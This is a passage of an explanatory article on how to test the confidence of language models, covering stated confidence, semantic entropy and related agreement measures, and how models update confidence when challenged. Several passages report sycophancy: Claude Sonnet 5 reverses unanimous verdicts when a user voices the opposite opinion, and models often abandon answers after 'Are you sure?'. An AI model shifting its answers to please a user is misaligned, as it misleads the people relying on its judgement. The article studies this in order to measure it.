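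A tester can avoid the arithmetic by stating the confidence threshold directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o passed more often as the stated threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence in an answer, estimated separately, was 80%, it passed half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Whether a system answers or passes therefore reflects its general readiness to answer as well as its confidence.

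### Three formats on the same questions

If these formats measure the same thing, they should at least rank a system's answers in a similar order. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They used six sets of 500 questions: popular facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult short-answer questions, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. Before running the study, they registered five hypotheses and the results that would support them.

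| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence ranks questions similarly in all three formats | Falsified |
| Answer agreement is better calibrated than a probe, and a probe better than stated confidence | Falsified |
| Mismatches between stated confidence and the other signals depend on features of the question | Not supported |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version differ in how well these signals match | Could not be tested |
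| Probes become informative in earlier layers for factual recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported |

The fourth test failed because the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, used almost only two of the five verbal labels, "certain" and "no idea".

For the first hypothesis, each model gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of the five labels in the sample table, and decided whether to answer or pass under the +1, −2 and 0 payoffs. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. A correlation of 1 means two formats rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Numbers and labels correlated at 0.126, labels and choices at 0.247, and numbers and choices at −0.069.

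The response formats account for some of this shortfall. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a format that gives nearly every question the same score cannot rank them well. A choice between two options also cannot perfectly match a finer scale. But these limits do not explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions to which they had given 90 or more, about 3,500 in all. Someone who is 90% sure expects 0.7 points from answering and none from passing, so on these questions the models' choices contradicted their stated confidence.

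The models' choice to answer or pass may often have been a better guide than the confidence number they gave, because they got many of the questions wrong and passing would frequently have saved them points. If so, the tester has more reason to distrust the number than the pass, although the correlations alone don't show which format is more accurate.

On the 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE than answer agreement but half its resolution. The confidence came from the five labels, which Ghosh and colleagues converted to numbers and then calibrated, so the result does not support the 0–100 scale. The advantage in ECE was also unreliable. Across all the available test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement, and the gaps between these and the probe were small enough to be due to chance.

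### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5 models of this size are far weaker than today's leading systems. Other small models also report very high confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models gave a confidence of at least 95% in more than 87% of their usable replies, and a ten-step verbal scale did not help.

Larger models also tend to repeat a few confidence values, though their numbers are more informative. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up 85% of GPT-5.2's replies and 92% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini reported 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95% confidence and was right on 85% of those questions. The AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini, so these values still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A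 scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model.

Some newer models may be more consistent when a tester switches between numbers and words, two formats that barely correlated in Ghosh and colleagues' small models. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their answers on confidence and less familiar dimensions such as effort and ability. They report that the ratings did not depend on whether the scale used numbers or words. They ran this check to validate the less familiar dimensions, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence.

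Rewording a request for confidence still has some effect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked two models for their confidence again with an equivalent wording. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a user had accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the new wording would have changed 4% to 9% of the decisions. Confidence under the original wording still distinguished wrong answers from right ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models and found that cues of approval or criticism in the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' token probabilities.

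The steadiness of a system's confidence ratings also varies with the questions. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) had Claude rate the same answers repeatedly and found a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 13 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

A model's stated confidence can be steady without being useful. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measure steadiness by how little the confidence varies across equivalent prompts, so a model that always gave "95%" would get a perfect score. Agreement between numbers and words is therefore most valuable when the confidence ratings also differ between right and wrong answers.

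None of these studies gave a large model all three of Ghosh and colleagues' formats. Newer models may be fairly consistent from one rating scale to another, but GPT-5-mini's results under high penalties show that ratings and choices can still conflict. A tester who wants to predict when a system will decline to answer should test that decision directly.

### The imitation objection

Lin and colleagues first raised the worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. They call a model honest if it can communicate what it represents internally without misrepresenting it, and a model that only imitates might not meet that standard.

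Lin and colleagues thought GPT-3 was unlikely to be imitating people's confidence, because its abilities were so unlike a person's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than they were at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied people's confidence about arithmetic, its stated confidence would have been far too high. Lin and colleagues also found that simple cues, such as the size of the numbers in a problem, could not explain the results.

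Their reply addresses imitation of people but not a related shortcut. GPT-3's training labels recorded its success rate on each type of problem, so it could have learned to recognise the type and state the matching rate without assessing the particular answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

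Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty between 0 and 1 that set the chance of a wrong answer. An estimator that knew the difficulty but ignored the answer scored well on the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. However, it would assign the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

Comparing a system's confidence in different answers to the same question can show whether that confidence depends only on the question. If a chatbot sometimes says that a composer was born in 1932 and sometimes in 1930, a confidence based only on the question will be the same for both answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues made this comparison with ten methods of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 models. Most of the methods distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings.

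Evidence from training data suggests that some models may learn how to express confidence separately from what justifies it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied open models whose training texts are public. For each stated confidence, they estimated the influence of texts related to the question and answer, and of texts that only resembled the request for confidence. In OLMo2-13B, the texts resembling the request more often had the greater influence. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the texts related to the question and answer did, so greater size did not prevent the problem.

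These estimates do not show that the question had no effect on the number OLMo2-13B gave. A model can learn how to write a probability from a text that does not determine which probability it writes. When Xia, Schoenegger and Roth left the stated number out of the calculation, the balance between the two kinds of text hardly changed. This suggests that their measure captures how the model reports confidence in general more than how it arrives at a particular number.

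*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether training could improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, which initially had an AUROC of only 0.554. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. Its AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the same confidence values among the questions before training, the AUROC was 0.501, about chance, so learning to produce plausible numbers was not enough to cause the improvement.

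The result is exploratory. An earlier version of the training, which Cacioli had registered in advance, failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong. The successful version also made the model's answers less accurate, and the model nearly always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Even this model might be recognising kinds of question it tends to get wrong. A tester could check this with pairs of questions that look equally hard, such as the birth years of two equally famous musicians, where the system reliably gets one right and the other wrong. If its confidence is the same for both, it is probably judging the type of question.

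## Repeating a question and measuring agreement

A tester can also ask a system the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer, without relying on what the system reports about itself. A system that has learned a fact well will usually repeat it, whereas one that is guessing will often give different answers.

### From ten answers to a score

The tester first asks the question several times, each time in a new conversation. In a single conversation, the model's input would include its earlier answers, so the answers would not be independent.

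The next step is to group the answers by meaning, because "1932" and "He was born in 1932" should count as the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The comparison has to take the question into account, because "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that the capital of France is Paris. Either a small model trained to recognise entailment or a chatbot can make these judgements. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, which agreed well with human raters.

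Suppose a chatbot answers ten times when John Williams was born, and the groups are seven answers of 1932, two of 1941 and one of 1930. The majority share is 0.7. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 for ten identical answers and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, for ten different ones. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 in this example.

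Each answer has its own share, while the entropy is a single value for the whole question. In the example, 1932 has a share of 0.7 and 1930 a share of 0.1, but the entropy is 0.80 whichever answer the tester wants to check. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, found that scores for individual answers were better than scores for the whole question at predicting whether a given answer was right. The share is also already on a probability scale, so a tester can use it in the Brier score without the conversion that entropy needs.

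Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If its true chance of answering 1932 is 70%, the observed share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. An answer with a 5% chance will be missing from a set of ten about 60% of the time, so a small sample tends to understate the entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed by treating every wording as a different answer. These figures are for a version that weights answers by their token probabilities, but the text-only version, which counts answers instead, did about as well.

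Mistakes in grouping can make the measured uncertainty too high. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one answer gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. In the John Williams example, if three of the seven answers of 1932 gave the full date, the groups would contain 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers. The majority share would fall to 0.4 and the entropy would rise to 1.28 nats, although seven of the ten answers would still give 1932 as the year.

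### The effect of temperature

Agreement also depends on the temperature. Halving it squares the probability of each token and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first becomes

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

and the second falls to about 0.16. The tester's estimate of the model's confidence has risen by 14 percentage points. With longer answers the rule applies to each token in turn, which makes the size of the shift harder to predict.

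A majority share that is well calibrated at one temperature will therefore usually be miscalibrated at another. Temperature affects the ranking of questions less. When each question has only two possible answers, halving the temperature doesn't change the order of their true majority shares, but it does produce more ties in a small sample. In the example, five answers all agree about 17% of the time at the original temperature and 43% at half that temperature, and questions with unanimous answers cannot be ranked against each other.

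Testers should report the temperature along with the result and, where providers let them choose it, keep it fixed when comparing models.

### Longer and partly overlapping answers

A biography contains many claims, and two versions may agree on some of them and not on others. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore check a long response one sentence at a time. The system writes $N$ more responses to the same prompt, and a chatbot judges whether each of them supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. If $x_i^n$ is the value for sentence $i$ and sample $n$, the sentence's score is

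$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 14 of 20 samples support a sentence, 5 do not, and 1 gets an unclear reply, the score is 5.5/20, or 0.275. Higher scores mean the sentence is more likely to be false.

Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators judged 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. The average scores of whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' scores, compared with at most 0.58 for scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation to 0.76, and replacing the chatbot with a small entailment model gave 0.74. Even a crude score based on how rarely the sentence's least common word appeared in the samples reached 0.65.

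Some of this success came from passages that GPT-3 had made up entirely, which are easy to spot. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the chatbot compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's other attempts. Agreement is most useful when the tester has no such reference.

Short answers can overlap in part too. Lin, Trivedi and Sun use the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", to which "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Instead of sorting answers into groups, they give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1 and treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. Let $W$ be the table of similarities, $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums and $I$ the identity matrix. One of their scores uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the network's Laplacian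 matrix $L$:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

$U$ is a count of meanings, but it need not be a whole number. If every similarity is 0 or 1, $U$ equals the number of groups, so it is 3 for the John Williams answers. For two answers with similarity $a$, $U = 2/(1+a)$. Unrelated answers therefore count as two meanings, equivalent answers count as one, and "Olympia" and "Greece" would count as 1.33 if their similarity were 0.5.

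A simpler score is 1 minus the average of all the entries in $W$. For groups of 7, 2 and 1 this is $1 - (49+4+1)/100 = 0.46$, the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, have different meanings. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes several other ways to summarise the same network, including kernel language entropy, which is high when the network splits into many disconnected clusters. Because comparing the answers is most of the work, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) recommends computing several of these scores and combining them into one.

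### Rewording the question

Repeating a question word for word cannot show whether the answer depends on how the tester happened to phrase it. SPUQ, one of the methods that Wang and Zhang review, asks several rewordings and measures how similar the answers are to the original one. It gives more weight to rewordings that stay close to the original question:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i s(y_0, y_i)\, s(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)}$$

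Here $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the original question and answer, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a rewording and its answer, and $s$ is similarity. Suppose three rewordings with similarities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 to the original question get the original answer, and a fourth with a similarity of 0.6 gets an unrelated answer. $C$ is then 2.75/3.35, or about 0.82, while a plain count would give 0.75.

The weighting only partly protects against a rewording that changes the question, such as one that seems to ask about the other John Williams. Even the original wording may allow two good answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun mention the question "When did the Philadelphia Eagles last win the Super Bowl?", which in 2023 could be answered with 2017, the season, or 2018, the year of the game.

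### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Agreement and stated confidence can fail in different ways, so several methods use both. The simplest is to ask for a confidence each time the question is repeated and then average the numbers for answers with the same meaning. Wang and Zhang describe three more elaborate methods:

- BSDetector asks the model whether its answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and scores the reply as 1, 0 or 0.5. The final confidence is 0.7 times the agreement score plus 0.3 times this number. An answer with an agreement score of 0.7 that the model calls correct gets 0.79.
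- SteerConf asks the question under instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the mean stated confidence by two penalties, one for confidence that changes with the instructions and one for answers that do. If five prompts give confidences of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree, the mean of 0.8 shrinks to 0.54.
- DiNCo also asks how confident the model is in rival answers. If it gives 85% to 1932 and 60% to 1941, which cannot both be right, DiNCo divides 0.85 by the total of 1.45 to get 0.59. It then averages this with the agreement score. With a score of 0.7, the result is 0.64.

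The designers of these formulas chose the weights themselves. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) instead learn the weights from data, by training a logistic regression to predict from a model's visible outputs whether its answer is right. A regression trained on one model also worked for others on the same set of questions, so a tester could fit it on a cheap model before moving to an expensive one. Fitting it still requires questions with known answers.

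### A comparison of 24 methods

In June 2026 Wang and Zhang published a direct comparison of 24 methods: four ways of asking for confidence, 11 measures of agreement, three methods that examine the model's reasoning, two that have several copies of a model debate, and four hybrids. They tested the methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the four question sets were open-ended: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage). The fourth, TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), was multiple-choice. They used 500 questions from each set for testing and another 50 for tuning. For methods that needed repeated answers, they sampled five at a temperature of 1.0.

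The table shows Wang and Zhang's results on the open-ended sets when they asked for a stated confidence five times instead of once and averaged the responses by meaning. The figures are means over the four models and three sets.

| Format | AUROC, asked once | AUROC, averaged | ECE, asked once | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number after reasoning | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Two candidates | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
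| Full distribution | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| Verbal hedge | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

Averaging helped every format, the weaker ones most. A tester who can make only one query does best with the full distribution, but the choice of format matters less with five queries.

Averaging sometimes made calibration worse when the model was nearly always right. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini got 95.6% of questions right when asked once to reason and then give its confidence as a number, with an ECE of 0.010. Averaging five replies raised its ECE to 0.108 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.065 to 0.106. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray answers pull the average confidence below the accuracy. If one answer in five differs, the share that agree is 0.8, which is too low for a model that is right 19 times out of 20. GPT-5-mini's AUROC on CoQA still rose from 0.682 to 0.727, but the model made only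 about 22 mistakes. A standard approximation gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.05, so the increase could be due to chance.

Measures of agreement that used no stated confidence did somewhat less well. The mean AUROCs of the 11 measures ranged from 0.756 to 0.783, with SelfCheckGPT at the top and semantic entropy near the bottom at 0.761. Wang and Zhang find that measures based on entailment generally beat those that turn each answer into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Such lists capture broad similarity of topic, which "born in 1932" and "born in 1941" share even though they contradict each other. SPUQ, at 0.776, was competitive but did no better than repeating the original question.

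SteerConf, a hybrid, had the highest mean AUROC of any method on the open-ended questions (0.826), barely ahead of the averaged full distribution. Its calibration was much less dependable, with a mean ECE of 0.162 and an ECE of 0.440 for GPT-5-mini on CoQA. Wang and Zhang attribute the 0.440 to GPT-5-mini overreacting to the most cautious instruction. DiNCo's mean AUROC was 0.817. BSDetector's was 0.776, slightly lower than the best measures of agreement alone, so adding a second signal does not guarantee an improvement.

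No method was best in every test. SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA and DiNCo did so on CoQA, while the averaged full distribution was best overall on TriviaQA. For GPT-5-mini, asking once for a number after reasoning gave the best calibration. T3, which has the model argue for each option before it assigns probabilities, did best on the multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.858 compared with 0.692 for semantic entropy. A tester should try a few methods on questions like those the system will face, because the averages hide large differences.

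### The same wrong answer every time

Measuring agreement cannot reveal an error that a system always repeats. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both depend only on the model's own distribution of outputs. If nearly all of that distribution is on one false answer, more samples will mostly repeat that answer.

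Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common consistent errors are. They counted an error as consistent if 15 sampled answers and the model's most likely answer were all wrong and all meant the same thing. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as models got larger, but the number of consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but measuring agreement would miss a greater share of them.

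Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on the consistent errors of four models, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because if every wrong answer in the test has complete agreement, right answers can at best tie with them. The more informative result is that the models' own judgements did better. When Tan and colleagues used the probability of "True" as the confidence, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, the AUROC on consistent errors was between 0.53 and 0.75. This gives some support to the hybrid methods, since a model's assessment can help detect errors that its repeated answers do not reveal.

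Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes more errors look consistent. A wrong one-token answer with a 90% probability at a temperature of 1 has a 21% chance of coming up 15 times in a row. At 0.5, its probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance of 15 in a row rises to 83%. Some of the errors they counted would probably have been less consistent at a higher temperature, though a firmly learned misconception would not.

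A tester can catch some consistent errors by asking a different model the same question. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Wang and Zhang cite research by Xue and colleagues that found the comparison informative even when the second model was weaker.

Tan and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions to other open models and trained probes on those models' activations to predict which answers were wrong. On consistent errors, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.81 when the other models had 3 billion parameters and 0.87 when they had about 70 billion, compared with 0.48 for semantic entropy. The method does not need the activations of the model being tested, so a tester with text-only access to that model can use it if there are enough marked answers to train the probes.

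The remedy is partial because models learn from overlapping texts and can share misconceptions. The 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models, and other pairs may share more errors. Disagreement also does not show which model is wrong, so a tester still has to look up the answer. The models should also answer separately. Wang and Zhang tested a method in which several copies of a model deliberate, and they suspected that copies with minority answers were switching to the majority answer. This can leave the copies agreeing on a wrong answer even though one of them started with the right one.

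### Agents

Agreement is harder to define when an AI system acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, observe that sentences can be compared by their meaning, but comparing actions also requires looking at their consequences. Two agents might search the same folders in a different order and find the same file, and the difference in order would not indicate doubt. Two emails with identical text have very different effects if one goes to the wrong person. Repeating a whole task is also expensive, and a tester cannot safely repeat one that sends real emails.

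Agreement is easier to judge if the tester can compare results. Two database queries, for example, can look quite different and still return the same rows. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) studied models that translate questions into such queries. Among the methods that need only the models' text output, those based on agreement did best, and running the queries improved them further.

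Another approach is to collect a confidence at every step and multiply them to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. The product can be wrong even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues imagine a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the product is still 25%, but the task always fails. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, they found that successes tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance of success for all but the shortest sequences.

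Lin, Lan and colleagues also tested stated confidence on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps. They scored it at several checkpoints against whether the task eventually succeeded. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Combining all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs, because many more runs reach the early checkpoints than the late ones. The researchers recommend reporting calibration separately for each stage, with the number of runs that reached it.

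## Challenging a system and giving it new evidence

Repeating a question in separate conversations shows how much a system's answers vary, but not how easily someone can change them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 for verdicts on short moral stories. On most stories, it gave the same verdict in all 21 separate attempts. But when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the share of these unanimous verdicts that it reversed rose by 17.5 percentage points. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between the strength of a belief and its stability. Measuring stability requires a conversation with more than one turn.

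### A protocol with a control

Suppose the tester asks whether the composer John Williams was born in 1930 or 1932, and a chatbot answers 1932 with 90% confidence. The question specifies the composer so that the chatbot doesn't later change its answer because it has switched to the guitarist of the same name. The tester copies this exchange into several new conversations and adds a different message to each. Every message ends with the same request for an answer and a confidence level.

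| Addition | Example | Reasonable change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | None on average |
| Bare challenge | "I think that's wrong." | A fall, if people object more often to wrong answers |
| Another party's opinion | "A friend who gets 80% of these questions right says 1930." | A fall that depends on the friend's reliability |
| Relevant evidence | A biography that gives the year as 1932 | A rise |
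| Irrelevant text | "The trumpet is a brass instrument." | None |

The tester should keep tracking the chatbot's confidence in 1932 even if it changes its answer. If it now replies "1930, 70%", its confidence in 1932 has fallen by 60 points, from 90% to 30%. Comparing the two stated numbers would suggest a fall of only 20 points. The effect of an addition is the average confidence in the first answer after that addition, minus the average in the control.

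Without a control, the tester would attribute answer changes to the challenge even when they would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang's control deletes the user's comment and keeps every other character of the conversation the same. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers in this control.

The wording of the control matters too. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave 200 trivia questions to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's mean stated confidence fell by 16 points after the user wrote "I think that's wrong". It fell by 10 points when the user asked the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, and by 1 point when the user wrote only "Again, briefly." The challenge therefore seems to lower confidence by either 6 or 15 points, depending on which message serves as the control. Huang and Zhang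 avoid this choice by deleting the comment.

### How far evidence should move confidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

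The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a confidence of 0.5 (odds of 1) rises to 0.8 (odds of 4), and a confidence of 0.2 (odds of 1/4) rises to 0.5 (odds of 1). A confidence of 0.95 rises by less than 4 percentage points. In all three cases the logarithm of the odds rises by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so log odds are a better scale than percentage points for comparing reactions to the same evidence.

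The friend in the table is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, so their disagreement is four times as likely if 1932 is wrong as if it is right. The chatbot's odds should fall from 9 to 2.25, or 69% confidence, so it should still answer 1932. A chatbot that had claimed 100% confidence would have infinite odds, and no ordinary evidence could justify lowering them.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, presented at an ICML workshop, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow this rule. One example compares two endings to the sentence "My favourite author is", William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. They measured how much the model's odds between the two names changed when the text first said "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how likely the model was to produce that remark after each name. The ratio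 of these two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio. For a coherent model, the change in log odds equals the logarithm of this ratio.

Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, on subjects from ten categories. The correlation between the expected and observed changes ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters, and it generally rose with model size. But the observed changes were too small. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1 between observed and expected changes, and the slope was below 0.5 for every model listed. With a slope of 0.5, evidence that should move confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 would move it only to 0.67.

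Random error in the estimated likelihood ratios would also flatten the slope, so it may explain some of this apparent sluggishness. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and Imran and colleagues used token probabilities, which they acknowledge may be a poor proxy for the beliefs that guide action. A tester who has only text can ask the model for the same quantities in separate conversations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the method to beliefs that models state in words during games. Both versions of the test measure only internal coherence, so a model that badly misjudges what a remark implies can still pass if its errors are consistent.

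### Predictable changes in confidence

Before evidence arrives, a coherent agent's credence is already an average over what the evidence might turn out to be:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(H \mid \neg E)$$

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 in a claim, and that the evidence will appear with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The agent expects to see it with probability 0.32. Its credence will then rise to 0.5, and otherwise it will fall to about 0.06. The average is $0.32 \times 0.5 + 0.68 \times 0.059 = 0.2$, the credence it started with. More generally, if $q_t$ is the credence after message $t$ and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything the agent knows by then,

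$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = q_t$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The agent can expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction.

Suppose the tester asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, and has told the system so. The question then carries no information. If the system's confidence still drops from 90% to 75% on average, the system is incoherent, because it could have foreseen the drop and should have said 75% in the first place. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models from 2023 changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked this question.

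Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested how uninformative messages affect a model's confidence in guessing games. The model received one clue per turn about a secret city or object and guessed after each. In some runs, the researchers replaced a clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." They made 40 comparisons across four models, two games and five measures of confidence. Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 comparisons and empty exchanges did so in 18, compared with about two expected by chance.

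Zhang, Yang and colleagues favour a measure based on asking the model whether the clues so far are enough to settle the answer. For Llama 3.1-70B playing the city game, this measure fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange. They consider the drop a strength because it penalises useless turns. Under the martingale condition, however, the drop is a fault, because the empty exchange removed no clues.

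Confidence in these games also depended on how the clues were presented. Llama 3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 87% when it received its clues about a city over several turns, but 73% when it received the same clues in one summary. The 70-billion-parameter version was more confident with the summary, averaging 88% compared with 81% over several turns. Accuracy was about the same in both formats, so better understanding of the clues in one format can't explain these differences.

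A system's own earlier answers can shift its confidence even if the user adds nothing. In *From Drift to Coherence: Stabilizing Beliefs in LLMs*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B each answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its previous answers in view. They read the probability of each option directly from the model. If the sequence were a martingale, the average probability of each option would be the same at every position. For Llama 3.1-8B, this average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A tester without token probabilities could look for the same drift by running many such conversations and comparing each answer's share at the first position with its share at later ones.

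On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1-8B picked the right option 50% of the time after its answer distribution had settled, compared with 78% when Kim and colleagues asked the question once. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. Additional training to reduce drift often, but not always, improved calibration. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition is necessary for coherent updating but does not guarantee calibration. For example, a system that reports 90% confidence after every message satisfies the condition whatever its accuracy.

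When a question has a right answer, a change of mind can also reflect the system's ability to solve it. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, ACL 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions for which every option is correct. The study tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as the conversation grew longer. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did, although models with that training also made more logical errors. Imran and colleagues, who measured a different kind of coherence, did find an improvement with size, so one kind of coherence is not a reliable guide to another.

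### When a challenge is informative

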